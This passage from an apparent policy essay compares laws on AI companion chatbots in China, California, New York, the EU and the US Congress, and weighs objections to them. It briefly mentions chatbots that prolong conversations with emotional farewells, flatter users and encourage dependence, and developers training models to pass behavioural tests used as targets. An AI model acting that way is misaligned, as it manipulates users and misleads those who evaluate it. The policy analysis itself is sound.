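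A high score shows that a model behaves in a certain way but doesn't show that it harms anyone. The scale used by Kirk and colleagues is unusual because their trial measured how different settings affected people. A regulator who wanted to limit relationship-seeking would therefore have more reason to use a scale like theirs than a count of friendly phrases. Developers also have a reason to train for any test used as a target, and a model that has learned to say goodbye properly in 200 test conversations may behave differently with someone who has talked to it for a year.

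### China's Measures on human-like AI

China has gone furthest in regulating users' attachment to AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research tools, unless these involve such interaction.

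Article 8 prohibits pandering to users to the point that it causes dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Under Article 10, a provider may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. These rules nearly turn the critics' view into law, although the Measures also encourage AI companions for older people.

Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must try to identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode. They must also tell all users that they are dealing with an AI, and conspicuously remind those who show signs of dependence.

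China's rules for AI companions require services to give users a reminder after two hours of use, but accounts differ on which users this covers. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* present it as a duty towards users who seem dependent. In City-Yuwa's translation, a separate sentence requires services to remind all users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) also describes the reminder separately from the response to dependence.

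Other articles address problems already seen elsewhere. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation without trying to prolong it, which would rule out the emotional farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. A provider that closes a service must announce it in advance if possible. Providers may not share chats with a third party without the user's consent unless another law allows it, which is the point in dispute in the sale of Character.AI.

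Fines are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and applies only when a violation has endangered life or health and caused harm. Character.AI took in that much in about four hours in August 2026. Regulators can also order a service to close, which is a stronger threat.

That threat, or the vagueness of the rules, led large companies to act before anyone forced them to. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the two biggest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. Both shut down their user-made characters around the day the Measures took effect, with ten days' notice, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao's users had three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a companion app from the same company.

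So far, users seem to be switching chatbots more than cutting back, as other chatbots have reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen. Just Security found that Maoxiang's restricted mode for minors left only four characters, all of them tutors, but that the app's privacy policy still treated age checks as optional. Minors can also register with an adult's identity or phone number. Regulators had acted against companion apps before the Measures. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, over sexually suggestive content that harmed minors.

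### California's two laws

California began with a much lighter law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

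The law mostly does not restrict adults' attachment to AI. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares US state laws with a draft of China's Measures. Xin describes the American approach as leaving the relationship to the individual's choice and intervening only for extreme dangers such as suicide. This is close to Altman's position on adult users, but adds protection against those dangers.

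California has since become far stricter about children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, after it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits users under 18 to one hour per session and two hours a day by default. Notifications and memory of earlier conversations are also off by default, though the memory rule is somewhat more flexible for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.

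Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively
- discouraging breaks, or asking for spending to keep the relationship going

The evidence supports some of these rules better than others. Experiments link relationship-seeking by chatbots to attachment in users, and link constant agreement to lower satisfaction with real social life. These findings give some support to the bans on simulated romance and excessive flattery, although the experiments involved adults. Memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The ban on claiming consciousness does not require chatbots to deny it, so they can still express uncertainty.

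The law also gives behavioural tests a practical use, because an operator must assess a new chatbot's risks before releasing it to children and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why. Independent auditors will check compliance. Just Security points out that China's safety assessment, by comparison, has no separate category for emotional dependence.

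Adam's Law cannot be evaluated yet because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most of its duties begin on 1 July. It repeals the older duties towards minors, which seems to leave six months in which neither the three-hour reminder nor the new time limits apply.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. It requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires a notice that the companion is not human, shown at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. Adults get these reminders too, so New York relies more than California on a remedy with little evidence behind it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

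Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule covers only disclosure, so a companion app that clearly states it is an AI can comply even if it is designed to make users dependent. A separate article bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but manipulation and harm are much harder to prove than a missing label.

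Europe's clearest action against a companion app came under an older law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because the company had no proper system for checking users' ages.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | No inducing dependence, no virtual partners for minors, two-hour reminders | Up to 200,000 yuan, or closure |
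| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs | Notice if users could be misled, suicide procedure | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| Adam's Law | The same chatbots, mainly where children may use them | Age checks, time limits, no simulated romance, audits | Lawsuits by prosecutors and harmed children |
| New York | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Notice at the start and every three hours, suicide procedure | Up to $15,000 a day |
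| EU Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Notice unless obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

In October 2025 US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter federal bill, the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks and frequent reminders. But in summer 2026, Just Security described US regulation of companions as a patchwork of state laws. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

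The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 ban certain tactics aimed at minors, such as messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it.

### A general assistant that becomes a partner

An adult might start using a general assistant to plan meals and, over a year, turn it into a romantic partner by telling it how to behave. This resembles the case of Vera and her customised version of Claude.

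California's law probably covers this assistant. Its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose is not decisive. The law exempts productivity and customer-service bots only if they have no other use. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, also expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Yet the law would change almost nothing for this user. She knows that her partner is an AI, so the company does not have to notify her, and the suicide procedure matters only in a crisis. If she were 16, Adam's Law would require the company, starting in July 2027, to take reasonable steps to stop the romance.

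Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* contrasts New York's definition with California's, which is slightly broader. New York's covers systems *designed* to simulate a relationship, and it refers to remembering the user and asking unprompted emotional questions. A company could argue that it designed a tool and that the user chose to treat it as a romantic partner. That argument would be weaker if the company had added memory and trained the model to ask how people feel.

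The Chinese Measures are harder to apply. They exempt work assistants, but not those that engage in sustained emotional interaction, so this assistant might lose the exemption. But it is unclear whether one user's behaviour is enough to bring a whole product under the rules. Doubao and Qwen removed their characters and kept their assistants, which suggests that their providers thought a general assistant was safe under the rules. Latham & Watkins think the Measures would probably not apply if the provider were outside China. Article 50 of the EU's Act covers the assistant, but it only requires a notice that this user does not need.

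The laws therefore do most for users of products that look like companions, and little for adults who use other products as companions. Companies have an interest in keeping the laws this narrow. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption based on a product's intended purpose, instead of how people use it, could exempt the assistants most people turn to for companionship.

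Regulating by use also has a drawback, because the provider would have to monitor private conversations for signs of love or dependence. A simpler approach would apply a few rules to every chatbot, regardless of the user's relationship with it, such as a ban on pleading when the user says goodbye.

### Objections to the laws

Free expression is the main legal objection in the United States. A ban on simulated romance or claims of consciousness restricts what a chatbot may say, and courts usually treat content restrictions with suspicion. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The case then settled without a final ruling. A time limit or a ban on selling chats is easier to defend because it does not depend on what the chatbot says.

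Rules for children can also restrict adults. Adam's Law requires an operator either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. An adult who wants a romantic AI companion may therefore have to prove their age, and Eichen and Leong explain that declaring it would not be enough under the proposed state regulations. Those regulations would allow methods that confirm someone is an adult without revealing anything else, which would address many of the privacy concerns if companies used them.

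The objection about expression is more serious in China. Article 8 forbids content that undermines "socialist core values" alongside content that encourages suicide. A companion chatbot must therefore avoid certain political opinions, which has nothing to do with protecting a lonely user from dependence.

Some users have lost AI companions they relied on for comfort. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that Li Linlin cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Just Security describes users mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, and parents relieved that their small children could no longer use companions. The Measures did not require companies to take companions away from adults, so much of this loss came from how companies responded to unclear rules. Lawmakers could have foreseen this. A law that makes closing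 a service the safest way to comply should at least require more than ten days' notice.

The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) make a related criticism in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They argue that the Measures define their terms loosely, leave it unclear which companies are responsible, and sort vulnerable users too crudely. They would consider users' mental state as well as age. This fits the evidence that lonely and unhappy people are most at risk, but companies would have to judge users' mental health from their chats, and could use the same information to keep them talking.

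Schimmelpfennig and colleagues object to uniform rules for a different reason. The effects of human-like design seemed to differ between countries, so they call for regulation that adapts to culture. Their country results are weak evidence for this, because they were exploratory and the experiments did not measure dependence or harm. The objection also applies less to national laws, which lawmakers can already fit to their own societies, than to global companies. A company might find it cheapest to build one chatbot to California's rules and sell it everywhere, or it might test a friendly manner on Americans and assume that people in Japan will like it too.
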